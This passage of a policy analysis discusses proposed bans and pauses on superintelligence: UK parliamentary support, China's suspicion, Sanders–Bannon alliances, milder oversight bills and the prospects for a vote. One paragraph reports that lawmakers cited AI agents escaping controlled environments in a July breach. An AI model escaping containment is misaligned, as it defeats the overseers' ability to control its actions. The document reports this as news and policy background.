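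Sobel has more support among individual members. In PoliticsHome he describes a coalition of over 125 parliamentarians who recognise superintelligence as a security threat. They support ControlAI's call for "binding regulations on the most powerful AI", so a member who joined because they wanted licences or audits could still vote against life sentences for improving an AI system's hacking skills. Sobel also wants Britain to put AI on the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027, which ministers could do without passing his bill.

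China's official press was suspicious of the idea of a slowdown. According to Alberto, the state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's September plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development". Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while keeping the export controls on chips, so a Chinese official could reasonably ask whether the plan's aim was to slow everybody down or to keep America ahead.

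### Support from left and right without a vote

Fear of superintelligence has produced some unusual alliances in American politics. Roll Call reports that Sanders spoke on 15 September at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington conference on AI legislation. Cappelletti reports that Sanders attended an AI conference that week, apparently the same one, alongside Republicans including Steve Bannon. Both men oppose letting a few technology companies decide everyone's future.

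An alliance like this brings attention but few votes. Bannon holds no office, and Republicans who supported the ban would have to defy their own party's president. The nearest Republican equivalent in the Senate, Josh Hawley, has sponsored a testing program rather than a ban, together with Richard Blumenthal.

People on the left and right who agree about the danger may also disagree about what to do. The American bill would create a large federal department with power over private companies, which many conservatives would dislike even if they wanted superintelligence stopped. In a separate bill, Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to pay for a public investment fund, and some Republicans might see the ban as part of the same programme.

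Legislators worried about AI can support milder bills more easily than a cap or ban. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, citing agents that had escaped from controlled environments, ExecutiveGov reports. Supporting one of these bills lets a member respond to the July breach without facing the objections about China, lost medical benefits or vague definitions. Voters also prefer guardrails to a ban when pollsters offer both.

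Milder bills have stalled too, so the ban's severity can't be the only reason it stalled. Preemption has divided people who otherwise want similar safety rules, and Republican leaders have had little reason to press for a law that Trump doesn't want. Few voters treat AI as a top issue, so members of Congress have faced little pressure to settle their differences. The ban's sponsors also introduced it less than six weeks before an election, which left almost no time for hearings.

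The Democratic victory in November removed one of these obstacles, but the party's leaders may not want to schedule a vote. Sanders and Casar had asked the party to make the bill a top priority if it won Congress, while several Democrats who may run for president in 2028 have chosen regulation instead. In September, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI. Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered officials to speed up a state law on independent oversight.

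Party leaders might hold a vote even if they expected the ban to fail in the Senate or be vetoed. Members who have warned about superintelligence without endorsing the bill would then have to take a position. That could help the sponsors identify supporters, but a heavy defeat would make it easier for the next Congress to ignore the sponsors. Leaders could reduce that risk by holding separate votes on the pause and the permanent ban, since some members might support only one.
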